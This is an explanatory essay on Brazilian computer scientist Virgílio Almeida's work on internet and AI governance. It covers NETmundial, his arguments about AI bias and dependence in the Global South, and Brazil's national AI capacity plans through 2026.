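# Virgílio Almeida on the Global South's Part in Governing AI

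## Who is Virgílio Almeida, and what did he learn from Brazil's internet diplomacy?

Virgílio Almeida is a Brazilian computer scientist who has worked since 2011 on the question of who makes the rules for digital technology. He has argued that countries such as Brazil need to be able to build and judge artificial intelligence (AI) for themselves. He also argues that they need a part in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that direct how people build and use AI. He has made these arguments in interviews, co-written essays and a Brazilian Academy of Sciences report from a committee he led. Brazil belongs to the Global South, a political grouping of the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

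Almeida worked on internet governance before he turned to AI. For about five years he ran the Brazilian government's information technology policy and the committee that steers the country's internet. In 2014 he chaired NETmundial, a world meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. In 2016 he wrote about algorithms with the data protection expert Danilo Doneda. He later said they wanted to apply the ideas of internet governance to algorithms, so how well those ideas worked for the internet matters for his later proposals.

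### From capacity planning to Brasília

Almeida studied electrical engineering at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) and spent a decade working first at the oil firm Petrobras and then at the state electricity utility. He earned a doctorate at Vanderbilt University in the United States in 1987 and became a professor at UFMG in 1989. He is now professor emeritus there and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Before his books on governance, he wrote about subjects such as e-commerce, performance modelling and capacity planning (the engineering of large computer systems under load), according to the AI Governance Workshop's *Virgilio Almeida*.

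Almeida had never worked in government when, at the end of 2010, a fellow scientist invited him to dinner with Aloizio Mercadante, soon to be minister of science and technology. Mercadante wanted him to head one of the ministry's departments. Almeida tells the story in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Virgílio Almeida*, an interview from about 2022 that is his fullest account of these years. The magazine lists him as secretary for information technology policy from 2011 to 2016. Data Privacy Brasil's *Virgílio Almeida*, a biographical note, dates the end of that job to 2015 and the end of his leadership of the internet committee to 2016. He was still speaking for the committee in November 2015, when he welcomed delegates in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2015). The exact month of his departure is unclear.

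### Twenty-one seats

The committee, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), dates from 1995. It is an example of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic community make rules together. In the older multilateral model, used at the United Nations, only governments negotiate and decide. Almeida prefers the multistakeholder model because governments could not run the internet alone, even if they agreed among themselves. Private telecommunications companies own the submarine cables, and the content and services come from society at large.

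CGI.br has 21 members: nine from government, four from business, four from non-governmental organisations, three from the academic community, and an internet expert who Almeida says is appointed by the ministry. No sector has a majority, but with the expert's vote the government could reach ten, one short of control. The government also supplied the coordinator, a post Almeida held because he was secretary.

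He says he avoided votes throughout his time in charge because they "separate people and create groups". Negotiation takes longer, but people accept the result more readily and for longer than they would a decision made by one side.

### The road to São Paulo

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, disclosed how widely the United States was spying on communications around the world. The targets included Petrobras and Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Almeida places the disclosures in late 2013, but they began in the middle of the year, as Rousseff said in her speech at the meeting (NETmundial, *Dilma Rousseff's Opening Speech*, 2014). The disclosures increased existing unease about ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. ICANN's decisions affect every country, but it is based in California and subject to the law there.

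Almeida presents the call for a world meeting as Brazil's response. He was in Seoul when his minister telephoned and told him to go to Bali, where preparations were under way, and several planning meetings in London followed. Rousseff gives ICANN a larger part. At the United Nations, she had already proposed a global framework for internet governance, but she said the "seminal idea" of the meeting surfaced in a conversation with ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, in Brasília on 8 October 2013. In Digital Watch's *Opening remarks* (2024), Demi Getschko, a long-standing member of CGI.br, agreed that the meeting owed a lot to ICANN. Brazil therefore convened the meeting together with ICANN, the organisation at the centre of the dispute.

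The government wanted something of its own to show the delegates, and Brazil's Congress was already considering the Marco Civil, a civil rights framework for the internet that set out users' rights and the duties of companies and the state. Almeida says that Rousseff worked with congressional leaders to pass it so that NETmundial would be viable. The bill had gone to Congress in 2011, well before the Snowden affair, after two years of public consultation, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). The hardest fight was over net neutrality, the principle that companies carrying internet traffic must not favour or block data based on its origin or the service it belongs to. Telecommunications companies opposed it and lost. The law as passed also generally required a court order before anyone could compel the removal of content. Rousseff signed it at the opening of the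 conference on 23 April 2014, within a day of the final vote, according to The World's *Brazilian president signs groundbreaking law ensuring net neutrality and privacy* (2014).

### Four microphones and one statement

Almeida remembers a stage with four microphones: one for governments, one for business, one for civil society and one for the technical and academic community. After one group spoke, the other three each had a turn before it could speak again. NETmundial's (2014) transcript of the session on working methods confirms his account. Each round had six slots, four for the groups in the hall and two for remote participants. Every speaker, whether minister or activist, had two minutes, and the organisers asked everyone to speak only once.

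Before the speeches, the organisers had received 188 written contributions from 46 countries. An executive committee with members from each group then wrote a draft from scratch, published it for two weeks and received 1,370 comments. During the conference, the session chairs and their advisers met at the end of the day to revise the text based on what they had heard. Anyone could watch, but observers could not speak.

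Almeida misremembers some small details of the meeting. He recalls 1,100 people from more than 100 countries, but NETmundial's closing press release (2014) gives 1,480 participants, including those online, from 97 countries. He also recalls two documents, a set of principles and a roadmap, but these were two parts of a single, expressly non-binding statement.

His account of how the meeting ended needs more correction. He says all the participants except India, Cuba and Russia approved the documents by acclamation. NETmundial's transcript, *Closing Session* (2014), shows that Almeida, as chair, proposed acclamation and called on those who had asked to speak only after the hall had risen and applauded. Russia rejected the text, complained that nobody could tell how the drafting committee had been chosen or why it had ignored Russian proposals, and said it would not implement such principles.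 India did not want to block the outcome, but its delegation had no mandate to associate itself with many of the recommendations. Cuba stated reservations and wanted the subject moved to the United Nations.

The fourth speaker, whom Almeida leaves out, was Niels ten Oever, who spoke for a group of civil society organisations. They were disappointed that the statement did not endorse net neutrality and did not condemn mass surveillance strongly enough. The lack of an endorsement must have disappointed the Brazilian hosts too, because Brazil had written net neutrality into law the day before and the statement only listed it among subjects for further discussion. Monika Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"*, gave the civil society objection as much prominence as those of the three governments.

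The meeting was not a failure. In NTIA's *Official statement USG delegation NETmundial*, the US delegation counted dozens of governments from every continent among the supporters. But Brazil could not speak for every Global South country it brought to São Paulo. India and Cuba objected partly that the text did too little for countries in their position. India wanted a commitment to internationalise the institutions that manage the internet, and Cuba wanted a call to close the digital divide.

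The conference also did not settle the choice between the multilateral and multistakeholder models. Rousseff saw "no opposition whatsoever" between them. She said governments should be equal among themselves, and no arrangement of governments should shut out the rest of society. According to Ermert, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia pressed for a special role for states. The statement called for all groups to participate but left the meaning of "equal footing" among them to be decided later.

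### What Almeida took from it

Almeida drew two lessons, though he was speaking only about Brazil, and applying them to other countries is an inference. One is that a country outside the leading powers can convene the others and shape what they discuss. He says Brazil gained "massive" prestige. Zahid Jamil, who spoke for business at the conference and described himself as coming from a developing country, drew a similar conclusion, that the multistakeholder model no longer belonged only to North America and Europe.

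The conference's benefit to Brazil's prestige is easier to show than its influence over rules. It backed the transfer of ICANN's core functions out of US government oversight, but the US government had announced that transfer before the São Paulo meeting. The clearest practical gain went to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting that makes no decisions. The conference's statement called for stronger and more stable support for the forum, and the head of Canada's internet registry announced that a group of backers would give it at least $100,000 a year.

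Almeida also learned from Brazil's loss of influence. In 2017 he joined the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of about 25 people that worked on security standards. It met in several countries over two years, but never in Brazil. He attributes this to changes in the government and says Brazil "lost relevance."

This is thin evidence, because the choice of venue is a weak measure of a country's influence, and a Brazilian who had run the country's internet policy sat on the commission throughout. CGI.br's later history suggests a somewhat different lesson. The committee lasted through changes of government, and in April 2024 it brought people from 79 countries to the same São Paulo hotel for a follow-up meeting, NETmundial+10.

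Almeida said at that meeting that the principles of 2014 were still relevant and gave a context for governing emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence. He also called principles "just the starting point", useful only with practices that put them into effect.

### Who chooses the people at the table?

In the same speech, Almeida said that everyone at the 2014 meeting had been treated equally in the decision-making. His claim is fair when applied to access to the microphones, but much less convincing when applied to the drafting.

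The main criticism of multistakeholder bodies is that a formally open process favours those with the money, staff and standing to use it. In *Moving multistakeholderism forward*, Anja Kovacs (2014) credited NETmundial with real achievements, but wrote that in its last hours a fairly small group, above all powerful governments, managed to override or replace widely agreed wording on net neutrality, mass surveillance and access to knowledge. Jeremy Malcolm, an intellectual property lawyer whom Ermert quotes, thought that industry lobbyists could still dictate language once the text moved from the main hall to smaller groups, although he preferred those groups, which worked in public view, to closed trade negotiations. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than Russia's complaint about the drafting, which could be put down to its preference for a UN mechanism, because Kovacs and Malcolm wanted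 the multistakeholder model to succeed.

Carlos Afonso, a civil society member of CGI.br, had given a similar warning from the platform on the first day. He said that participation was not an end in itself, and that governments and "very powerful forces" sometimes take hold of such spaces.

A related complaint is that these bodies choose their own leaders. Almeida, as chairman, personally invited the co-chairs, as NETmundial (2014) announced that February, though according to Jamil the stakeholder groups picked their own liaisons to the committees. It is hard to see how a single conference organised in a few months could have done this differently, but a permanent body has less of an excuse.

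### The NETmundial Initiative

Later in 2014, ICANN, CGI.br and the World Economic Forum launched the NETmundial Initiative, which they named after the conference and intended to be more lasting. It was an online platform where people could present projects that applied the São Paulo principles and find partners for them. The organisers planned a 25-member council on which they would hold permanent seats, and critics promptly compared it to the UN Security Council. The Internet Society, a leading organisation of the technical community, declined to take part.

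It is not clear who proposed the permanent seats, but Almeida was one of the Initiative's leaders. He sat on its first council as CGI.br's representative, and his signature comes first on CGI.br's *Public Declaration on the NETmundial Initiative* (2014), the organisers' main reply to the critics. The signatories wrote that the community would shape the new body and that CGI.br "would never agree with top-down, closed decision-making processes".

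They wrote on behalf of all 21 committee members. Eleven members signed, and Almeida was the only one of the nine government members to do so. Four days later he chaired a meeting where another member, Percival Henriques, pointed out that not everyone had taken part in the drafting. Almeida answered that quick reactions are sometimes necessary, according to the minutes, CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 28 de novembro de 2014* (2014). The committee then agreed that future working groups should include every sector when taking a position and circulate the text to all members before release.

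According to the same minutes, CGI.br stayed in because members thought their presence gave the Initiative credibility and could keep the other partners from acting hastily or unilaterally. Almeida had asked ICANN and the World Economic Forum not to publish anything on the website unless all three organisations agreed. The Internet Society's representative, a guest that day, called CGI.br the solution rather than the problem and urged it to lead an open public discussion.

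On 1 December the committee went further in CGI.br's *Further clarifications on the NETmundial Initiative for discussions in the MAG* (2014). It said the Initiative would have no permanent seats, make no policy decisions and not compete with the Internet Governance Forum, and that criticism had already led to several changes in the plan. This was a real concession, but a transitional council would still choose the first members, by consensus within each community, and wider validation would begin only with the second term.

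The council elected five co-chairs when it met in São Paulo in 2015, Christoph Steck reported in *NETmundial Initiative defines its scope and activities*. Two of them, Almeida and Chehadé, headed organisations that had founded the Initiative. The seats reserved for the Internet Governance Forum and the technical community stayed empty. ICANN and the World Economic Forum withdrew, and the Initiative's mandate ran out in July 2016. No second council was formed.

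At CGI.br, Almeida could be patient because the division of seats was settled before any discussion began. The Initiative had not settled its seats in advance, and its founders had already decided who would start the conversation before they sought consensus.

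## Why does he think systems and rules made elsewhere serve poorer countries badly?

Most of Almeida's reasons come from short answers in the interview that Pesquisa FAPESP printed in September 2022, where he was discussing digital platforms in general. The economic ones come from slides about AI that he presented to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies on 30 August 2021. His reasons are separate arguments, and some have much better evidence than others.

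### Data colonialism

In his interview with Pesquisa FAPESP, Almeida discussed data colonialism, the charge that companies from rich countries extract data from poorer ones much as colonial powers extracted natural resources. He credited the idea to researchers in the United States and England. He said large companies need data from around the world to train facial recognition and recommendation systems, while the poorest countries have the data but not the technology. In his view, these countries give their data away without knowing it, and the companies' economic power grows.

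In *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados?*, Silveira connects this idea with dependency theory, a Latin American school of thought that traced the region's poverty to its place in the world economy as a seller of raw materials. The comparison with mining is imperfect because a country that hands over data still has it, but the country loses the profit from the finished product and any say in how the product works.

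The charge also doesn't quite fit Almeida's main example of a system that serves poorer countries badly, in which the search engines seemed to use too little material from those countries, not too much.

### Beautiful women in 42 countries

Araújo, Meira and Almeida (2016), in *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness*, studied the photographs Google and Bing returned for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman". They translated the phrases into each country's official language, ran them for 42 countries on Google and 22 on Bing, and collected the top 50 photographs for each search. A face-recognition service, Face++, estimated each woman's age and classified her as Asian, black or white. The researchers kept only photographs with a single face and required at least 20 per search, which left 17 countries on Bing.

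They then compared the two searches, counting a negative stereotype in any country where black women made up a significantly larger share of the "ugly" results than of the "beautiful" ones. On Google, black women averaged about 2% of the "beautiful" results and 19% of the "ugly" ones. Araújo and colleagues reported the stereotype in 86% of countries on Google and 76% on Bing. Women in the "beautiful" results were also significantly younger than those in the "ugly" results in 69% of countries on Google and 82% on Bing.

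The figures for race are somewhat too high. The researchers accepted any z-score (a measure of how far a difference exceeds what chance would produce) beyond 0.83, but the one-sided test at the 5% level they describe requires 1.645. With that cut-off, the stereotype appears in their published scores for 29 of the 42 countries on Google, not 36, which is still a clear majority. Brazil is among the ten strongest cases.

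Almeida recalled in the interview that in Nigeria and Kenya "the beauty standard was a young, blonde woman". The paper supports only part of this, and it has no data on hair colour. In Nigeria, the search results for "beautiful" and "ugly" women differed by both race and age. In Kenya they differed by age, but black women were about as common in both sets of results. Kenyans may still have seen mostly white faces in both searches, since the test did not compare the results with the country's population.

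Almeida and his colleagues looked for an explanation in a second paper, *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (Magno, Araújo and colleagues, 2016). They gave each image a digital fingerprint that would still match after resizing, and counted how many images each pair of countries had in common. Countries with the same language shared many images, while countries with different languages shared almost none. When they restricted searches to websites in each country's own internet domain, the language clusters nearly disappeared, and the share of black women rose for almost every search in Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia. Kenya was not part of that test.

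### What chatbots assume

Those results describe two search engines a decade ago. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) put some of the same questions to a model behind ChatGPT. Between March and May 2025, they had it choose between two places 20.3 million times, on questions such as where people are more beautiful. The model favoured wealthier, Western places, and they concluded that such bias is "not a correctable anomaly" but part of how generative AI works.

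A re-test a few months later makes that conclusion hard to defend. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices among 15 countries, but sometimes set the question inside a task such as writing a news article or a video script. On subjective questions, the ranking gap between richer and poorer countries varied by about two places depending on the task. Asking the question on its own, as Kerche and colleagues did, produced answers more favourable to rich countries than the models' average. Three of the models, one each from France, China and the United States, leaned towards the Global South on subjective questions, so a model's bias does not simply follow its maker's nationality.

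Getting a wrong answer about one's own country is a bigger problem than being ranked low for beauty. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers varied by country, as with the legal drinking age, but the questions did not name one. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies. Coincidence would explain 26%, because some countries share the American answer (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21). The most common fault was fairly mild, with the model giving the local answer and adding the American one. But in 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when the constitution was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.

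Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that models favour the larger countries within a language. The models over-represented Brazil and favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. This supports Almeida's concern about former colonies that share a rich country's language, but it suggests that Brazil is less affected than smaller countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), most of the model families studied also imitated the views of people in richer countries more accurately.

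### Who gets a moderator?

Almeida said, without giving a source, that Facebook concentrates most of its content moderation on five English-speaking countries and has much less elaborate systems for other countries. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to disclose how many moderators they have for each language, so outsiders can check the related claim that platforms assign more moderators to some languages than to others.

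*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares those numbers with the volume of posts. Relative to volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic received on average 55% of English's allocation of moderators on YouTube and 7.5% on X. The Media Leader gives 9% for Portuguese alone on X. These figures support the general direction of Almeida's claim, but they are broken down by language rather than country and concern users in the EU.

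They also do not show a simple divide between rich and poor. Of X's 2,294 moderators, one spoke Dutch and 41 spoke Portuguese, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Money probably explains part of the pattern. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which concentrates on Africa, attributes poor moderation there partly to companies' neglect of markets that seem unlikely to bring in much profit. Profit is a weaker explanation for why X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, even though Italian had 78 times as many posts.

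### The economic warning

In his slides *Uso de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil*, Almeida (2021) lists three fears about AI. Labour-saving AI would hit developing countries with labour-intensive exports hardest, resource-saving AI would hurt countries that export natural resources, and power would concentrate in the few companies and countries that supply AI to the world. He does not explain in the slides how these would happen. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) had made the same three arguments in detail six months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*.

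Korinek and Stiglitz model the effect of labour-saving AI on a poor country that owns little capital and lives by selling labour, for instance by exporting clothes. Automation raises world output but also raises the share that goes to capital, so workers receive a smaller share of a larger total. If labour's share fell from 50% to 45%, output would have to grow by more than 11% for workers to come out ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz show that unless capital is already very abundant, output grows too little, wages fall, and the exporting country becomes poorer in absolute terms.

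The same reasoning about labour applies to natural resources in a country that sells oil or ore. When producers learn to use less of a material, they pay a smaller share of their income to its exporters.

When the winners and losers from automation live in the same country, its government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. But Bangladesh cannot tax the owners of a robot factory in Germany, and no world body exists to do it. This is the strongest economic reason for poorer countries to want a part in making international rules, although Almeida does not mention it in his slides.

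These results come from a model, not measurements of trade, and the model has exceptions. Over time, higher profits lead people to invest more, which can raise wages again. In the simplest version of the model, workers always gain in the end, but they do not if skilled workers or owners of scarce land capture the benefit. The argument about resources looks the weakest. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that AI data centres use a lot of energy but expected overall demand for energy and materials to fall. That prediction seems less safe after several years of heavy data-centre construction. They also expected exporters of oil and exporters of rare earths to fare very differently, so there is no single answer for Brazil, which exports oil, iron ore and food.

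The argument about concentration is that a digital service is expensive to create but cheap to supply to one more customer, so the largest supplier can usually undercut the others. Korinek and Stiglitz add that the governments best placed to break up such a company have little incentive to do so when it is based in their country and earns money around the world. Chinese and French models now compete with American ones, as the tests described above show, but for most poorer countries those models are also foreign.

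### Should the rules be the same everywhere?

Almeida said in the interview that most of the rules for the digital world come from a few companies in the Northern Hemisphere, especially in the United States. Asked whether the rules should be the same everywhere, he answered, "Of course they shouldn't," citing differences in culture and habits and the enormous gap between rich and poor countries. Most formal government policies on AI are also still in high-income countries, according to *AI*, a note by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank.

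In his own slides, however, Almeida proposes banning social scoring, the manipulation of behaviour, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and real-time biometric identification, and placing extra duties on high-risk systems. This list closely follows the AI law that the European Commission had proposed four months earlier. Almeida evidently does not mind foreign rules that Brazil's legislators have examined and chosen to adopt, so he is probably objecting to rules that a country never had the chance to refuse.

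Different rules in each country also have drawbacks. In a 2026 Bot Populi essay, another writer urges Global South countries not to copy foreign models but admits that their regulators often lack money and bargaining power. Even the EU has struggled to enforce its rules. Badly designed local rules can protect the companies they are meant to restrain. For example, a strict limit on training with protected data hurts a new Brazilian developer more than a large foreign company that already has its data.

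Almeida also warned that companies that fear fines may remove too much content and stray into censorship. He recalled a 2015 meeting in the United States where technology executives asked President Rousseff about regulation, not incentives. He concluded that most companies want rules because rules give them security. Nearly 200 different sets of rules would give them much less security.

### Would better data be enough?

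Engineers could correct some of these faults without new laws. A local search setting removed much of the problem in the image study, and Araújo and colleagues addressed their recommendation to the search engines. Almeida accepts that technical work can help. He cited an American hospital algorithm that assigned less money to black patients than to equally ill white ones, and said it was possible to correct the discrimination once researchers had exposed it.

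But more data would solve only part of the problem. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions gave American answers more often than the same models before that training, so some of the bias comes from how companies turn a model into an assistant. Even when the researchers named the country in the question, the more accurate models' remaining errors were more likely to be American answers. The Bot Populi essay warns that giving dominant companies more local data would deepen poorer countries' dependence on them. On this view, the complaints about data colonialism and poor representation are compatible, because both concern who decides how companies use the data.

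Fixing these systems also depends on someone wanting to do it. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 researchers and practitioners who build tools to detect harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Social media companies, which could earn more elsewhere, restricted their access to the data they needed.

Almeida wants laws to hold companies accountable for unwanted content. When a student he co-supervised studied radicalisation on YouTube, they could not determine the algorithm's role because companies do not reveal how their algorithms work. Kerche and colleagues want independent audits of AI models for a similar reason, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). The moderation figures show that laws can make companies disclose information, since platforms published them only when European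 law required it.

But countries could hold the power to require a repair jointly. A platform could ignore a law passed in Mali much more easily than one passed in Brussels, and a common international standard might protect Malians better than their own parliament could. However, lawmakers in Brussels answer to Europeans. Their law revealed how X treats Portuguese speakers in the EU, but it does not require X to hire anyone who can read Quechua in Peru.

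## What does he say Brazil must build for itself?

A country can hardly regulate an AI system, or reject one for good reasons, unless some of its own people understand how such systems work. Almeida addresses this problem most fully in *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a report by the Brazilian Academy of Sciences. He coordinated the working group and was one of the 16 people who drafted the report, so it represents the group's views, not only his.

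### More than a user

The group wrote that Brazil could not risk being only a user of AI that others design. Relying on other countries and large companies could damage Brazil's security and sovereignty and make its firms less competitive. The group gave no example of this happening, and the danger depends partly on how the suppliers behave.

Its other argument, which holds even if every supplier behaves well, is that countries that want to build on AI must understand the principles behind it or depend more and more on those that do. In the group's view, Brazil did not yet have a broad command of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and so lacked the expertise to analyse their results or criticise the products that companies built on them. The researchers who exposed the bias in the American hospital algorithm Almeida cited could do so only because they knew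 how to test it.

The group's best example of what AI could do for Brazil is detecting Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found in the Americas. A company in California has little commercial reason to work on the disease, which mostly affects poor people from the countryside. Researchers had already trained a neural network to recognise it from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Early detection lets doctors treat the parasite before it damages the heart.

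### Where Brazil stood in 2023

According to the group, about 60% of leading AI researchers were in the United States, compared with 11% in China, 10% in Europe and 6% in Canada. São Paulo, the only Brazilian city to stand out, came 44th in a ranking of 50 cities for AI talent, four places below Buenos Aires. American universities awarded about 1,800 computing doctorates a year, while Brazil awarded fewer than 400 in 2016. Brazilians published about a tenth as many AI papers as Americans, which still put Brazil in the top twenty in some rankings. But most of the AI patents filed in Brazil were based on technology from the United States.

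The doctorates matter most for the group's argument, because a country could have none of the world's leading researchers and still have enough competent ones to check a product before a hospital buys it. Brazil's shortage is a little less severe after adjusting for population. The country has about three-fifths as many people as the United States, so the gap in doctorates per person is roughly three to one.

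Brazil also loses many of the people it trains. Foreign companies pay far more than Brazilian research grants. The group described a vicious circle in which low stipends and poor conditions discourage talented students from academic careers, leaving fewer people to teach the next generation. It also wrote that the gap between the leading countries and the rest was growing exponentially, and that Brazil could face an unprecedented technological decline. It offered no measurements for either claim.

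### People before machines

Most of the recommendations concern capacity building, which means developing the people, research, data and computing that a country needs to make, judge and regulate technology. The group's first priority was people. It wanted scholarships at market rates for students who tutor others in AI, partly because teaching a subject helps tutors understand it better. It also wanted international research centres that would draw foreign specialists to Brazil, and clearer legal protection for professors at public universities who start companies. Without measures like these to keep people in the country, some of the benefit of more training would go to foreign employers.

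The group proposed research centres that combine AI with other fields, including virtual centres that link specialists at different institutions in a region. It suggested extending a programme that CGI.br, the science ministry and Fapesp (São Paulo's research funding agency) set up in 2021 for health, farming, industry and cities.

The group wanted schools to teach children the basic ideas of computing and AI, and it saw promise in software that acts as a personal tutor. It suggested that Brazil study a partnership with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the American non-profit Khan Academy, so it seems to have been open to foreign technology. It also wanted the models used in education to be open to public scrutiny and adapted to Brazilian pupils, which requires local experts no matter who built the original model.

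The group's most protective recommendation concerns data. Foreign companies and governments want access to Brazil's large databases, such as those of the public health system, the farm research agency Embrapa and the banks. The group asked for a policy on who may use them, especially foreigners, and for a national network of data centres under a federal institution. This is a practical response to the worry about data colonialism. It is also the closest the group came to recommending computing infrastructure, as the group did not propose a supercomputer or a national language model.

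The group suggested a new agency to fund research and development, with about R$1 billion a year for five years and then around US$200 million a year. It thought this comparable to what leading countries spend. By the government's figures from the following year, the proposed budget was close to Italy's R$6 billion over five years but far below Germany's R$29 billion over seven.

In this report, scientists asked for more money for science, and their interests also show in what they wrote about regulation. They reasonably wanted legislators to justify each restriction and explain why existing laws were not enough. But they also hoped that no regulation would limit the development of Brazilian science and technology, which is hard to reconcile with their own call for laws to reduce AI's risks, or with the bans Almeida had proposed to the Chamber of Deputies in 2021.

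### Machines that complement people

Almeida returned to the subject in slides for Brazil's national science and technology council, *Desafios para aumentar a capacidade digital e investimentos em P&D do Brasil* (2024). Under the title "Pro-Human AI", he called for machines that complement people and presented this as a Brazilian vision. He illustrated his concern about inequality with a chart by the American labour economist David Autor.

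The slides do not explain how a country would get such machines. The academy's group had come closer when it discussed schools. AI complements teachers if it gives them more time for work such as encouraging creativity, but replaces them if a school hires less qualified people and leaves the teaching to the software. The same product could do either, so the outcome depends largely on the people who buy it and decide how to use it.

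Almeida cited as an example the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing and data. He said its aims include faster innovation, a more diverse group of researchers and greater public trust, but he did not describe a Brazilian version in detail.

### The R$23 billion plan

On 29 July 2024, the council met to consider a much larger proposal, set out in the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), or "AI for the Good of All". The government planned to invest R$23.03 billion (about US$4 billion at the time) between 2024 and 2028.

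| Area | Planned investment, 2024–28 |
|---|---|
| AI in business | R$13.79 billion |
| Infrastructure and development | R$5.79 billion |
| Public services | R$1.76 billion |
| Public understanding and training | R$1.15 billion |
| Projects with immediate impact | R$435 million |
| Regulation and governance | R$103 million |

The government's total is more than four times what the academy's group had suggested, but the two sums are not equivalent. The group was costing a single agency. The government's total included R$12.72 billion in credit, more than half of the whole, and companies would have to repay much of it. Another R$2.9 billion, from the ordinary federal budget, still needed confirmation each year.

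The priorities differ too. Public understanding and training received 5% of the money, less than the R$1.8 billion for one supercomputer, although research grants elsewhere in the plan would also support students. Regulation and governance received less than 0.5%. If a country needs AI expertise partly to judge what others sell it, that is a small share to spend on the people who would do so.

It is not clear that the academy's report influenced the plan. The government's account of the drafting lists two working meetings of the council, 38 documents with more than 300 proposals, and six workshops, but does not name the academy. Almeida's slides for the council make some influence plausible. The Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), a Senate committee's evaluation of the policy, instead describes the plan as building on the government's AI strategy of 2021.

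### What had arrived by late 2026

The committee found no published table of what the government had authorised and spent on AI each year, so in December 2025 outsiders could not readily tell how much of the R$23 billion had been authorised or spent. It also complained that the policy lacked numerical targets and deadlines. This seems unfair to the 2024 proposal, which had both for many of its actions, such as 5,000 new university places in AI within three years. The committee's criticism of the lack of baseline figures and regular indicators was stronger, because without them nobody can tell whether the spending has improved anything. Its rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, was hardly neutral, having been science minister in the previous government, but the finding that the budget table was missing does not depend on his opinion.

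The supercomputer is late. In August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced that it would go to a science park near Natal, in the north-east, as Vilela reported in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Its planned capacity is 7,200 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), compared with 27 for Santos Dumont, currently Brazil's most powerful machine. The real gap is probably smaller, because manufacturers usually rate AI computers on less precise arithmetic. The 2024 proposal was for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, but the science minister, Luciana Santos, has since spoken of the top ten.

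The foundation buying the machine initially moved the deadline for bids from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential election. Queiroz pointed out in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (2026) that a new government might inherit the project. Lula's win has reduced that risk, although his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, rejected the result and asked for it to be annulled, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

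But on 29 October the foundation suspended the tender again to revise the technical specifications. Bidders will have 35 working days once it publishes the new version, so it will probably not choose a supplier until 2027, as Queiroz explained in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (2026). The supplier could then take up to 520 days to deliver, so researchers may not have the machine until 2028 or 2029.

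Other parts of the plan have also slipped. The government had allowed 12 months to build a robust language model in Portuguese, but in August 2026 a national model was still only planned, as part of a computing project in Rio de Janeiro that should start operating in July 2027. It had allowed 24 months to develop accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in AI. A separate chip project, based on an open design called RISC-V, is now expected to take 10 to 15 years. Work on a Brazilian alternative to foreign cloud services had got as far as an agreement between public bodies to design it.

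### How much independence is enough?

Brazil cannot make everything it needs for AI, and very few countries could. Even the RISC-V project involves a partnership with about 70 countries. This limit is compatible with what the academy's group asked for, which was the ability to understand AI and choose between systems. The group wanted foreign specialists and partners, not self-sufficiency. The limit is a problem for the group's more ambitious claim that buying foreign technology was not enough and that Brazil needed products of its own to compete abroad. R$1 billion a year will not achieve that across the whole field, but it might in a few areas where Brazil has unusual data or needs, such as tropical farming and neglected diseases.

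A harder problem for the government is that infrastructure in Brazil can remain under foreign control. Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to make its own decisions about the digital infrastructure, data and systems it depends on, and having a computer near Natal does not guarantee it. The revised tender gives national production a 20% weight in choosing the supplier, but Queiroz points out that a company could meet the local manufacturing requirement while foreign firms still controlled the main AI chips. The supplier must also provide some computing power before the machine is ready, and the tender documents do not clearly require this temporary capacity to be in Brazil.

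The partners in the Rio project, the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, have agreed to transfer technology and train people. But until Brazilians can run and modify the system without them, the country will only have added a Chinese supplier to its American ones. That would still help Brazil bargain, as long as its engineers know how to move their work from one supplier to another. The academy's emphasis on people therefore looks wiser than the government's emphasis on machines, although engineers with nothing to work on will probably leave.

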